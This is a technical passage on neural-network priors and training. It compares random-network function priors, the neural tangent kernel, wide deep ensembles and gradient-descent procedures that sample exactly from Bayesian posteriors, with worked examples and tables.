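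| Inputs in the product | Number of eigenfunctions | Share of variance, each | Share of variance, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 7 | 6.8% | 47% |
| 2 | 21 | 0.53% | 11% |
| 3 | 35 | 0.015% | 0.52% |
| 4 | 35 | 0.015% | 0.52% |
| 5 | 21 | 0.0044% | 0.093% |
| 6 | 7 | 0.0044% | 0.031% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0027% | 0.0027% |

The constant function and the single inputs account for almost 88% of the variance. Parity on all seven bits accounts for about 1/2,500 as much as a single input, although the program that computes it is hardly longer.

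Because a classifier keeps only the sign of the output, we need the Gaussian density, and not just a small eigenvalue, to work out how often the network computes parity. We multiply each of the 128 outputs by its parity label and call the results g, so the network computes parity exactly when every entry of g is positive. The density is proportional to exp(−½gᵀMg), where M is the inverse covariance matrix of g. When all entries are positive, gᵀMg is at least 61 times the sum of their squares, and integrating the density over these values gives a probability of parity below 10⁻⁶¹. The average probability over all functions is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. This prior therefore makes parity at least 20 orders of magnitude less probable than the average function, which has no short description.

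Finite networks can behave differently this far into the tail. Suppose a network has 20 binary inputs (coded 0 and 1), 100 hidden ReLU units, and weights and biases drawn uniformly from the integers between −31 and 32. Twenty hidden units are enough to compute parity, because they can make the output zigzag between −1 and 1 as the number of ones increases. This construction fixes 521 of the network's 2,201 weights and biases, so by the counting argument of Buzaglo and colleagues, parity has a probability of at least 64⁻⁵²¹, or 2⁻³¹²⁶. Random sampling would practically never produce parity, but parity is still far more likely than the average function on 20 bits, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶. Whether parity counts as improbable therefore depends on the network's width and on which functions it is compared with.

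### How good are the complexity measures?

Parity also illustrates the objection that the computable measures used in the experiments are weak proxies for Kolmogorov complexity. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm splits parity's 128-bit string into 13 words, which gives a complexity of 91, more than four times the value for copying one input. Another measure is the length of the shortest Boolean expression that joins "and" terms with "or". Parity needs 64 terms of seven factors each, the most terms that any 7-bit function needs. A third is the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs at which flipping some bit changes the output. For parity this is 1, the maximum. Compression algorithms also overrate the complexity of the digits of π, which look random but come from a short program. Lempel–Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which isn't a property of the function.

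Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that their result doesn't depend on using Lempel–Ziv complexity. They repeated the analysis with the length of Boolean expressions, with the critical sample ratio and another measure of sensitivity to flipped bits, and with entropy, which depends only on the proportion of ones in the string. Probability fell as complexity rose under every measure. They also trained networks on targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, which fixes the entropy at its maximum, and the error still tended to rise with Lempel–Ziv complexity. A preference for outputs that are mostly zeros or mostly ones therefore can't be the whole explanation.

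The reply convincingly supports the claim that probable functions are simple, since they are simple by every measure. It gives much weaker support to the idea that networks rank functions by their shortest programs, because the measures could agree and still all misjudge the same functions, as several do with parity. A better explanation is that the prior favors functions that the architecture can express compactly. Mingard's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, makes this exact for a discrete type of network that corresponds one-to-one to "or of ands" expressions. The prior of these networks exponentially favors functions with a short expression of this kind, so parity is complex for them.

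### Activation, depth and weight scale

If how easily a network expresses a function depends on its architecture, changing the architecture should change which functions random networks favour. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift* by sampling random networks with two real-valued inputs and evaluating them on a grid, which turns each function into a grayscale image. They measured complexity by the average frequency in a Fourier decomposition of the image, the average order in a polynomial decomposition, and Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

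Nearly all random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply with larger weights or greater depth. In a ReLU network, larger weights mostly change the function's scale, not its shape. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and nearly a step for large ones, so larger weights do change the function's shape.

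| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| More units per layer | None |
| Larger weights or more layers, ReLU | Almost none |
| Larger weights or more layers, tanh, sine or Gaussian | Large increase |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Decrease to some of the lowest levels |
| Layer normalization, which rescales the values within each layer | Removes the effect of weight scale |
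| Multiplying hidden values with one another | Increase |

For ReLU networks on Boolean inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that going from two hidden layers to eight shifted the prior towards lower complexity. The kernel recursion suggests that this happens because each extra ReLU layer raises the covariance between the outputs at different inputs, making those outputs more similar.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. They report that its random functions look like white noise and that it is practically useless for learning. ReLUs and residual connections may therefore be popular partly because engineers were searching for priors that suit real data. The pattern extends to transformers. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 generated fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens, and replacing the activation function with tanh or sine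 made the sequences more complex.

A strong preference for low frequencies hurts generalization when the target function has high frequencies. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of integers by their sum modulo 10, 7 or 4, where a smaller modulus means a higher frequency. The ReLU network generalized only for modulus 10. For moduli 7 and 4, it could fit the training set perfectly but failed on new inputs. Networks with some other activations learned all three versions once the researchers tuned the scale of the values entering the activation. The harder versions needed a larger scale. Other activations failed at every scale, so matching the target's frequency isn't sufficient.

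### Weakening the bias on purpose

The bias of ReLU networks is so hard to change that it is difficult to prove the bias causes good generalization. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoided this problem by using tanh networks. When the standard deviation σ_w of the initial weights is large enough, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Raising σ_w from 1 to 8 in a network with ten layers of 40 units gradually weakened its bias on the 7-bit functions.

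The researchers trained both versions to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than the other. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set does no better than chance on any target.

The network with σ_w = 8 was still heavily biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produces the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more often than the average function. But it mostly produces complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability at complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1 the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is roughly what they measured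 at σ_w = 1. With α = 0.9, functions that are 100 bits more complex are a thousand times more likely as a group, although each one is less likely than each simpler function.

A larger σ_w also changes where gradient descent starts, so the higher error alone doesn't show that the prior is responsible. But when Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by an estimate of how well functions at each complexity fit the data, the product matched the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks. For the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), increasing σ_w or the depth of tanh networks likewise shifted the prior towards complex functions and increased the test error. The evidence there is only a correlation, because there are too many functions to do the same calculation.

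### Zipf's law

The case α = 1 has another description. If one ranks functions from most to least probable and the ranking follows complexity, a function of complexity K comes after roughly 2^K others. A probability proportional to 2^(−K) is then proportional to 1/rank, which is Zipf's law, best known from the frequencies of words. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their counts fit

P(r) = 1/(r ln N),

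where r is the rank and N = 2¹²⁸ is the number of functions. The formula has no adjustable parameters. It spreads the probability evenly over doublings of rank, so ranks 1,000 to 2,000 hold as much as ranks 1,000,000 to 2,000,000, namely 1/128.

Their often-quoted figure of 39 orders of magnitude between the most and least probable functions comes from extending this formula to the last rank. Under the formula, only about the first 10⁸ functions have an expected count of at least one in 10¹⁰ draws, and they hold only about a fifth of the total probability, so the formula is an extrapolation for the rest. The lowest probability it predicts is about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, but parity has a probability below 10⁻⁶¹ in the infinitely wide network above. Although they sampled a different network, the parity result shows that a prior over the same functions can fall well below Zipf's law for the least probable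 functions.

In an October 2025 thesis, Mingard makes the stronger claim that neural network priors universally follow Zipf's law and that such a prior is necessary for efficient learning. Roughly, a prior that falls more slowly than Zipf's law leaves too much probability on the enormous number of low-ranked functions, and one that falls faster underfits many targets. The thesis lists the paper behind this result as unpublished. The claim of universality needs qualifying, because the thesis includes learning machines that break the law and perform worse, as well as infinitely deep chaotic tanh networks, whose prior is uniform.

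Even if a useful prior must follow Zipf's law, following it isn't sufficient, because the law fixes only the list of probabilities, not which function has which probability. Shuffling the functions at random among the ranks would preserve the law, but the most probable functions would then almost certainly be incompressible, and the prior would be useless for recognizing digits.

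## Where gradient descent takes a wide network

Gradient descent starts with a function drawn from the function-space prior and changes it until it fits the data. For a wide network trained on squared error, the functions at the end of training also follow a Gaussian process, so we can compare its mean and covariance with those of the conditioned prior. The formulas for the trained network's mean and covariance involve a second kernel, because the NNGP kernel κ describes how random functions vary but not how a training step changes them.

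### The tangent kernel

Take training inputs x₁, …, x_N with targets y₁, …, y_N, and the loss

L = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

As the steps of gradient descent get smaller, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve, the gradient flow. Along this curve, the weights θ change at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σ ∇f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists the derivatives of the output at xᵢ with respect to every weight. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, whether or not x is in the training set. Substituting the expression for dθ/dt gives

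df(x)/dt = −Σ Θ(x,xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x,x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x').

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced Θ as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Θ(x,x') measures how much a training step at x' changes the output at x. If it is positive, raising the output at x' also raises the output at x, and if it is zero, the step has no effect at x.

In the two-weight perceptron, the output before taking the sign is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its derivatives with respect to the weights are x₁ and x₂, so Θ(x,x') is x·x'. This is 1 for the inputs (1,0) and (1,1) but 0 for (1,0) and (0,1), which is why training on (1,0) left the output for (0,1) at its random starting value.

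The perceptron's kernel never changes because its output is linear in the weights. With a hidden layer, the derivatives depend on the weights, so Θ is random at the start and changes during training. Golikov (2020) points out in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* that the equation for df/dt is therefore incomplete, since finding Θ at each moment requires following all the weights. In very wide networks, Θ can be found without following them.

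### Why the kernel is fixed in a wide network

The two-input example used the ReLU network f(x) = √(2/n) Σ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), with independent standard Gaussian weights. The derivative with respect to vᵢ is √(2/n) max(0, wᵢ·x). The derivative with respect to wᵢ is √(2/n) vᵢ x if the unit is active, meaning that wᵢ·x is positive, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the derivatives at x and x' and adding them up gives

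Θ(x,x') = (2/n) Σ max(0, wᵢ·x) max(0, wᵢ·x') + (x·x') (2/n) Σ vᵢ² aᵢ,

where aᵢ is 1 if unit i is active at both inputs and 0 if not. The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights.

Both terms are averages over n independent units, so by the law of large numbers they approach fixed values. The first approaches κ(x,x'). In the second, vᵢ² averages 1, and a unit is active at both inputs with probability (π − θ)/2π, where θ is now the angle between them. For inputs of length 1, the limit is

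Θ(x,x') = κ(x,x') + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Θ is 1 + 1 = 2 for identical inputs and 0.609 + 0.333 = 0.942 for inputs 60 degrees apart. At finite width, Θ(x,x) varies between random networks with a standard deviation of √(12/n), which is 0.35 at width 100 and 0.035 at width 10,000.

Θ hardly changes during training. Every derivative above contains a factor of order 1/√n, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√n. The output still changes by a finite amount because about n weights each contribute a change of order 1/n. Θ, however, is an average over units, so it changes only slightly when each unit does. ReLU units can switch on or off abruptly, but only if their wᵢ·x started close to zero, which is true for a share of order 1/√n. The total change in Θ is therefore at most of order 1/√n.

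This argument relies on the factor 1/√n in front of the sum. With a factor of 1/n, Θ changes during training even at infinite width.

Jacot and colleagues proved both halves of the result for deep networks. At initialization, Θ approaches a deterministic kernel given by a recursion like the one for κ. For ReLU layers with the scaling of the example, each new layer multiplies the old Θ by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle whose cosine is the old κ, and then adds the new κ. A second hidden layer raises Θ(x,x) to 3 and Θ(x,x') to 1.351. Their proof that Θ stays constant sends the layer widths to infinity one after another. It also assumes a smooth activation function, although they didn't think this assumption was necessary.

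Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, let all the hidden layers grow together. They compared the network with its linearization, which replaces f by

f_lin(x) = f_start(x) + ∇f_start(x)·(θ − θ_start).

The linearization is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of the input. For squared loss, a small enough learning rate and a limiting kernel Θ that is invertible on the training set, the outputs of the network and its linearization provably stay within order 1/√n of each other throughout training, where n is the network's width. The learning rate is small enough if it is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ on the training set.

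### Solving for the end of training

With Θ constant, the training equation is linear and has an exact solution. Let X be the list of training inputs, Y the targets, and e = f(X) − Y the list of errors. On the training set, the equation reads de/dt = −Θ(X,X)e, so

e(t) = exp(−Θ(X,X)t) e(0).

If Θ(X,X) is positive definite, all the errors shrink to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that this matrix is positive definite for distinct inputs of length 1 whenever the network has biases, at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function with a bounded slope.

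At a new input x, the total change is −Θ(x,X) times the integral of e(t) over all time, and that integral equals Θ(X,X)⁻¹e(0). The network at the end of training is therefore

f_end(x) = f_start(x) + Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ (Y − f_start(X)).

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a minus sign where the formula above has a plus sign. The plus sign is correct, because at the training inputs the two kernel factors cancel and the right-hand side becomes f_start(X) + Y − f_start(X) = Y. With a minus sign, it would be 2f_start(X) − Y, which doesn't fit the data.

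The trained network's function is its random initial function plus a correction that cancels its initial error on the training set. The tangent kernel Θ determines how far the correction spreads to other inputs. Suppose the target at x is 1 and a network starts with the outputs −0.5 at x and 0.8 at x', 60 degrees away. The correction is 1.5 at x and 0.942/2 = 0.471 times that at x', where the network ends at 1.51. A second network that starts at −0.5 and −0.8 receives the same correction and ends at −0.09 at x'. Both networks fit the training example exactly, but their outputs at x' still differ by 1.6, as they did before training. Θ is zero between x and the input opposite it, so the output there doesn't change.

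Grosse (2021) explains in the lecture *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization* that gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. For the linearized network, gradient descent therefore makes the weight change with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data.

The solution also gives the order in which the network learns. The part of the error along an eigenvector of Θ(X,X) with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt), so the parts with large eigenvalues disappear first. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457, whose eigenfunction is almost constant, followed by 0.00108 and 0.00078. An error that is nearly the same for every digit therefore shrinks about 42 times faster than the next component. If training stops early, the network has learned mainly the components with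 large eigenvalues, which are usually less noisy. Early stopping therefore adds a further bias, toward the eigenfunctions of Θ with large eigenvalues rather than those of κ.

### The distribution of trained networks

We can now derive the distribution of f_end over random initializations. Let A(x) = Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹, a list of weights with one entry per training example. Rearranging the formula gives

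f_end(x) = A(x)Y + [f_start(x) − A(x) f_start(X)].

The first part is the same for every initialization. The bracket is a linear combination of values of f_start, which is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel κ. Trained networks are therefore a Gaussian process too, with

mean(x) = A(x)Y

cov(x,x') = κ(x,x') − A(x)κ(X,x') − κ(x,X)A(x')ᵀ + A(x)κ(X,X)A(x')ᵀ.

Lee and colleagues derived this distribution and its counterpart at every earlier point in training. It describes an infinitely large deep ensemble, a collection of networks trained on the same data starting from independent random weights. The mean is the ensemble's average prediction, and the variance measures how much its members' predictions differ.

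Zanger and colleagues show that the output heads of an infinitely wide network remain independent throughout training on squared loss. Training one head changes the shared hidden layers too little to affect the others.

The conditioned prior has the same form, with B(x) = κ(x,X)κ(X,X)⁻¹ in place of A(x). Its mean is B(x)Y, and in its covariance formula the last two terms cancel. Comparing the variances gives

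trained variance = conditioned variance + (A − B) κ(X,X) (A − B)ᵀ.

The extra term is never negative, so members of a wide deep ensemble disagree at least as much as draws from the conditioned prior. B is the best linear rule for predicting a random function's value at x from its values on the training set. Gradient descent uses A instead, which removes less of the initial randomness.

In the two-input example, A = 0.471 and B = 0.609. At x', the trained networks have mean 0.471y and variance 0.648, while the conditioned prior has mean 0.609y and variance 0.629. The trained mean is 23% smaller, but the variances differ by only 3%. This is because, by the formula, the means differ by (B − A)y = 0.138y and the variances by (B − A)² = 0.019. The gap between the means grows with the target y, whereas the variances don't depend on it. If y = 3, the means are 1.41 and 1.83.

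Similar error bars are therefore poor evidence that two methods make similar predictions. Even the similarity of the variances is partly due to the example having one hidden layer, as the recursions for κ and Θ show for the same pair of inputs:

| Hidden layers | Conditioned mean | Trained mean | Conditioned variance | Trained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609y | 0.471y | 0.629 | 0.648 |
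| 2 | 0.684y | 0.450y | 0.532 | 0.587 |
| 3 | 0.738y | 0.434y | 0.455 | 0.547 |

Each added layer gives an observation at x more influence at x' under conditioning, but slightly less under gradient descent. With three hidden layers, the variance after training is already 20% larger than the variance after conditioning.

### Why this is not a posterior in general

In the trained distribution, κ sets the initial randomness and Θ sets the correction, whereas a Gaussian-process posterior uses one kernel for both. Jacot and colleagues note that the trained mean is the posterior mean for a prior with kernel Θ. However, that posterior would have a variance of 2 − 0.942²/2 = 1.556 at x' instead of 0.648.

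No Gaussian prior with mean zero has the trained distribution as its posterior for every training set that consists of one input of length 1. Suppose one did, with kernel k. Matching the means requires k(x,x')/k(x,x) = Θ(x,x')/Θ(x,x), and the same must hold with x and x' exchanged, so k = cΘ for a constant c. When the training and test inputs are 60 degrees apart, the posterior variance is then 1.556c, which equals the trained variance of 0.648 only if c is 0.417. But at 90 degrees, the same calculation requires c to be 0.474.

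Lee and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that gradient descent doesn't sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. This is correct if the model must be chosen before seeing the training inputs. For one fixed list X of training inputs, one can always build a matching prior by adding A(x)z, where z is a random Gaussian list, to an independent Gaussian process with the trained covariance. Observing Y then fixes z and leaves exactly the trained distribution. But A depends on X, so different training inputs would need a different prior.

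The two distributions are the same when Θ is a multiple of κ, because then A = B. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network with no biases and an identity activation function. The distributions also match if training changes only the output weights, which removes the second term of Θ. This is one of several ways to make gradient descent produce posterior samples.

Between these cases, the result depends on how fast each layer learns. Suppose the hidden weights of the example have c times the learning rate of the output weights. The second term of Θ then has an extra factor c, and the trained mean at x' is

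(0.609 + 0.333c)y / (1 + c).

It falls from 0.609y at c = 0 to 0.471y at c = 1, and approaches 0.333y for large c. The conditioned prior doesn't depend on c, because conditioning involves no learning rates. A shared learning rate corresponds to c = 1 when the formula has √(2/n) in front of the sum. If the output weights absorb this factor, as they do in most software, a shared learning rate corresponds to c = 2/n. A very wide network with one hidden layer then learns almost entirely through its output weights and ends close to a posterior sample. This doesn't happen in deeper networks, because the weights between hidden layers still contribute.

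### Tests on finite networks

In their paper, Lee and colleagues tested the trained distribution most directly with 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units. They trained every network from its own random start on the same 128 examples, using all the examples at every step. They evaluated the networks at points on the line between two training inputs from different classes. The mean and variance of the 100 outputs followed the formulas closely throughout training. The conditioned prior gave a similar but noticeably different distribution.

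Jacot and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version of this experiment, training ten networks at each of two widths, all with three hidden layers, on four points on a circle. Even at width 50, the spread of the trained functions was close to the theoretical spread.

Other tests by Lee and colleagues looked at single networks and asked whether the linearization predicts how a particular network trains:

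| Network | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden ReLU layers, various widths | 128 MNIST digits, 131,072 steps | Relative change in Θ was close to 1/n, below the theoretical bound of 1/√n |
| 5 hidden ReLU layers of 2,048 units | 256 CIFAR-10 photographs of horses and planes | Linearization closely predicted outputs, loss and individual weights |
| Wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer | All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, batches of 8, with momentum | Outputs and accuracy of the network and its linearization agreed well |

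The residual network is the most realistic of these, but it tests a weaker claim than the 100-network ensemble does, because its linearization uses the network's own derivatives at its random start rather than the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues found that the kernel computed from those derivatives predicts the training of finite networks better. This is because training changes Θ by only about 1/n, whereas the random initial Θ differs from its infinite-width limit by about 1/√n. A network can therefore train almost linearly while its predictions differ from those of the infinite-width formula.

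All these experiments also used small learning rates. The error of the linearization fell with width but grew with the size of the training set, so a width that is enough for 128 examples may not be enough for 50,000. In Jacot and colleagues' experiments, 200 training steps visibly increased Θ at width 500 but hardly changed it at width 10,000.

In 2019, Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate in this regime, but acknowledged the objection that it could be too simple to describe them. Grosse was more cautious in 2021, noting that the linear approximation requires wider networks than people normally use. He added that linearized training still performed worse than the best networks, which probably do more than fit a linear model. The infinite-width theory now has a chapter in a textbook, Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning*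 (2025). Whether the theory describes a given network depends on how much that network's kernel changes during training.

### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes and labels y = ±1, it is log(1 + exp(−yf)). The derivation of the tangent kernel still works if the derivative of the new loss replaces the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ:

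df(x)/dt = Σ Θ(x,xᵢ) yᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))).

The right-hand side is no longer linear in f, so the output at time t is not a linear function of the initial outputs, and its distribution over initializations is in general not Gaussian.

Training also has no end point, as in the perceptron example, because no finite weights minimize this loss on data the network can classify perfectly. With one training example labeled +, Θ(x,x) = 2 and an initial output of zero, the output at x takes about 11,000 units of time to reach 10 and about 240 million to reach 20.

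The constant-kernel approximation needs the weights to stay close to their starting values. With this loss, the weights eventually move too far at any fixed width, so one has to fix the training time first and then let the width grow. Lee and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained on MNIST with cross-entropy. Some outputs kept growing, and the linearization error became much worse late in training if the network and its linearization had already separated before this growth began.

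If the kernel stays constant, the random initial function matters less and less as training continues. In the two-input example, the output at x' rises by 0.471 for every unit that the output at x rises, so it eventually becomes positive whatever its initial value. Every sufficiently wide network that trains for long enough on a + at x will therefore predict a + at x'. Conditioning the prior on the same label gives a + at x' with probability only 0.71. Squared loss with a target of 1 gives nearly the same probability, 0.72, but the choice of target is arbitrary, and a target of 2 gives 0.88.

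## Training procedures that sample exactly from a Bayesian posterior

A wide network trained by ordinary gradient descent isn't a posterior sample, because κ determines the distribution of its initial function while Θ determines how training corrects that function. Fairly small changes to the training procedure remove this mismatch. Some produce samples from the posterior under the network's original prior, and others produce samples from the posterior under a different prior.

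### Sample, then optimize

A linear model has the form f(x) = φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the input. If the weights w are independent standard Gaussians under the prior, then drawing w from the prior and running gradient descent on the squared error until the model fits every training target exactly produces an exact draw from the posterior given those targets. Alexander Matthews, Jiri Hron and colleagues presented this procedure as "sample-then-optimize" at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

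The proof splits w into two parts, one in the span of the training features φ(x₁), …, φ(x_N) and one perpendicular to it. The training outputs depend only on the first part and determine it. Every gradient is a combination of training features, so gradient descent moves the first part to the value that fits the targets and never changes the perpendicular part. Conditioning also fixes the first part at that value and leaves the perpendicular part with its prior distribution, because perpendicular parts of a standard Gaussian vector are independent.

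Training the two-weight perceptron on the target w₁ = 1 left w₂ at its random initial value, so the trained weights were an exact sample from the posterior given w₁ = 1. Under that posterior, 0.84 is the correct probability of a + on the third input. The other figure, 3/4, came from conditioning only on the sign of w₁. To sample from that distribution by gradient descent, one can also draw the target at random, as the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, and then train w₁ to match it. With N labels, the targets have to come from the joint prior distribution of the N outputs, restricted to the correct signs, which is difficult to sample from when N is large.

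The proof requires the weights to have equal prior variances. Suppose w₁ has standard deviation 1 and w₂ has standard deviation 2, and the model must output 1 at the input (1,1). The posterior means of the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, in proportion to their variances. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so it ends at 0.5 and 0.5 on average. Making each weight's learning rate proportional to its prior variance restores the match with the posterior.

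### Training only the last layer

A network's output is linear in its last-layer weights, with the last hidden layer's values as features. Sample-then-optimize therefore applies if one freezes the hidden layers at their random values and trains only the output weights. For a very wide network trained this way, the tangent kernel is κ. In the ReLU example, the trained networks' outputs at x', 60 degrees from the training input, have mean 0.609y and variance 0.629, exactly as under the conditioned prior.

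Lee and colleagues pointed out this case in 2019. It shows that gradient descent can produce exactly the same distribution over functions as the conditioned prior. But the hidden layers learn nothing and serve only as random feature extractors, an objection that He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh raise in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020).

At finite width, the procedure samples the output weights correctly for the hidden weights it has, but the hidden weights keep their prior distribution. In the exact posterior, hidden weights that make the observed targets more probable become more likely. In the example, the output at x has variance A given the hidden weights, and A averages 1 over random hidden layers. A target of 3 is more probable when A is large. At width 100, observing this target raises the average of A to about 1.2 in the exact posterior, while last-layer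 training leaves it at 1. At width 10,000, the exact posterior average is about 1.002, so the difference is negligible.

In *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022) draw the hidden weights from the prior and the output weights from their exact posterior given those hidden weights. They prove that, for targets with Gaussian noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution and the exact posterior over all the weights goes to zero as every hidden layer gets wider. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. The theorem covers convolutional and attention layers as well as fully connected ones.

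Hron and colleagues add to the earlier result that the posterior of any fixed, finite set of weights approaches the prior. They show that, for all the weights together, the divergence between prior and posterior approaches a constant, which equals the divergence between the prior and posterior over functions.

### Adding the missing variance

He et al. trained every layer and still obtained a posterior sample by changing the starting function instead of the correction. The kernel is Θ = κ + Θ_h, where Θ_h is the contribution of the hidden weights. The starting function has covariance κ, so the missing covariance is Θ_h.

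Their remedy is to add a random function δ to each network. In the ReLU example,

δ(x) = √(2/n) Σ vᵢ aᵢ(x) (uᵢ·x),

where vᵢ is the initial output weight of unit i, aᵢ(x) is 1 if the unit is active at x before training and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is a fresh draw of its incoming weights. For any network, the recipe is to draw a second set of random weights, set those of the last layer to zero, and multiply the rest by the derivatives of the output at the start of training. In the example, δ has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.333 between inputs 60 degrees apart, which is exactly Θ_h.

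Because δ stays fixed during training, adding it doesn't change the derivatives with respect to the trained weights, so Θ stays the same. He et al. prove that δ is independent of the network's initial function in the infinite-width limit. The sum f + δ therefore starts as a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, and gradient descent updates it using the same kernel. After training, its mean at x' is 0.471y and its variance is 1.556, which match the posterior under a Gaussian-process prior with kernel Θ.

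To check the construction on finite networks, He and colleagues trained ensembles of networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x sin(x). The ensemble with δ reproduced the mean and error bars of the posterior with kernel Θ. The ensembles without δ had similar means but narrower error bars.

### Two posteriors with different priors

The posterior with kernel Θ is a Bayesian posterior, but its prior is not the function-space prior of random networks, which has covariance κ. Guess and Check would sample this posterior only if it drew the sum f + δ on each attempt, instead of a network.

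| Procedure | Prior it conditions | Mean and variance, one hidden layer | Mean and variance, three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer training | Kernel κ (random weights) | 0.609y, 0.629 | 0.738y, 0.455 |
| Ordinary training of all layers | None | 0.471y, 0.648 | 0.434y, 0.547 |
| Training of all layers with δ | Kernel Θ | 0.471y, 1.556 | 0.434y, 3.24 |

Adding δ leaves the average prediction unchanged but moves the variance further from that of the conditioned prior. With one hidden layer, the variance at x' is then almost two and a half times as large as under conditioning. Part of the increase comes from scale, since Θ(x,x) is 2 while κ(x,x) is 1. But halving Θ throughout still gives a variance of 0.778 and a mean of 0.471y. The remaining difference arises because the outputs at x and x' have different correlations under the two priors, and rescaling doesn't change a correlation.

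He et al. prove that when the targets have no noise, the posterior with kernel Θ is always at least as uncertain as an ordinary deep ensemble.

The literature often confuses these distributions. He and colleagues note that earlier authors used "NTK-GP" for the distribution after ordinary training, and they reserve "NTKGP" for the posterior with kernel Θ. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes averaging over many initializations as giving an exact correspondence with a Gaussian process whose kernel is the NTK, but this is true only of the average prediction. The claim that "wide networks trained by gradient descent are Bayesian" can therefore be true of Θ and its posterior mean without applying to random networks that fit the data.

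The choice of prior matters in practice for getting reliable error bars, and He and colleagues don't claim that theirs is always better. They trained ensembles on the first 700,000 records of a dataset of flight delays in 2008 and tested them on later flights. The ensembles with δ did slightly worse than ordinary ones on flights soon after the training period, but better on later flights. On handwritten digits, their error was about 0.2% higher than that of ordinary ensembles. When they mixed in images of letters, which none of the networks could label correctly, the ensembles with δ made over 15% fewer errors on the images they classified with at least 60% confidence. On photographs, there was no clear advantage of this kind. The experiments suggest that a wider prior can prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar data, but they don't test whether trained networks resemble random ones.

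### Noisy targets

Real measurements contain noise, so a posterior shouldn't force the function through every target. For targets with Gaussian noise of variance σ², sample-then-optimize needs two changes. One adds a fresh random error εᵢ to each target, and the other adds a penalty for moving away from the starting weights w₀. The procedure then minimizes

Σ (yᵢ + εᵢ − φ(xᵢ)·w)² / 2σ² + ½|w − w₀|²,

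where each εᵢ has variance σ². *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits this version to a 2010 paper by Papandreou and Yuille, so the idea is older than the 2017 workshop paper. He and colleagues trace related ideas to astrophysics.

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the training features, and let S = (I + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance of the weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

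w = S [w₀ + Φᵀ(Y + ε)/σ²].

The mean of w is SΦᵀY/σ², the posterior mean. The bracket has covariance I + ΦᵀΦ/σ² = S⁻¹, so w has covariance S S⁻¹ S = S. Because w is Gaussian and has the posterior's mean and covariance, it is an exact posterior draw. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that the same draw has an explicit formula, but evaluating it directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training outputs, a calculation that gradient descent avoids.

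Both changes are necessary. With last-layer training and σ² = 0.25, the very wide ReLU network gives these results at the training input itself:

| Change to training | Mean at x | Variance at x |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy target and pull towards the starting weights (exact posterior) | 0.8y | 0.20 |
| Pull towards the starting weights only | 0.8y | 0.04 |
| Noisy target only | y | 0.25 |
| Pull towards zero only | 0.8y | 0 |

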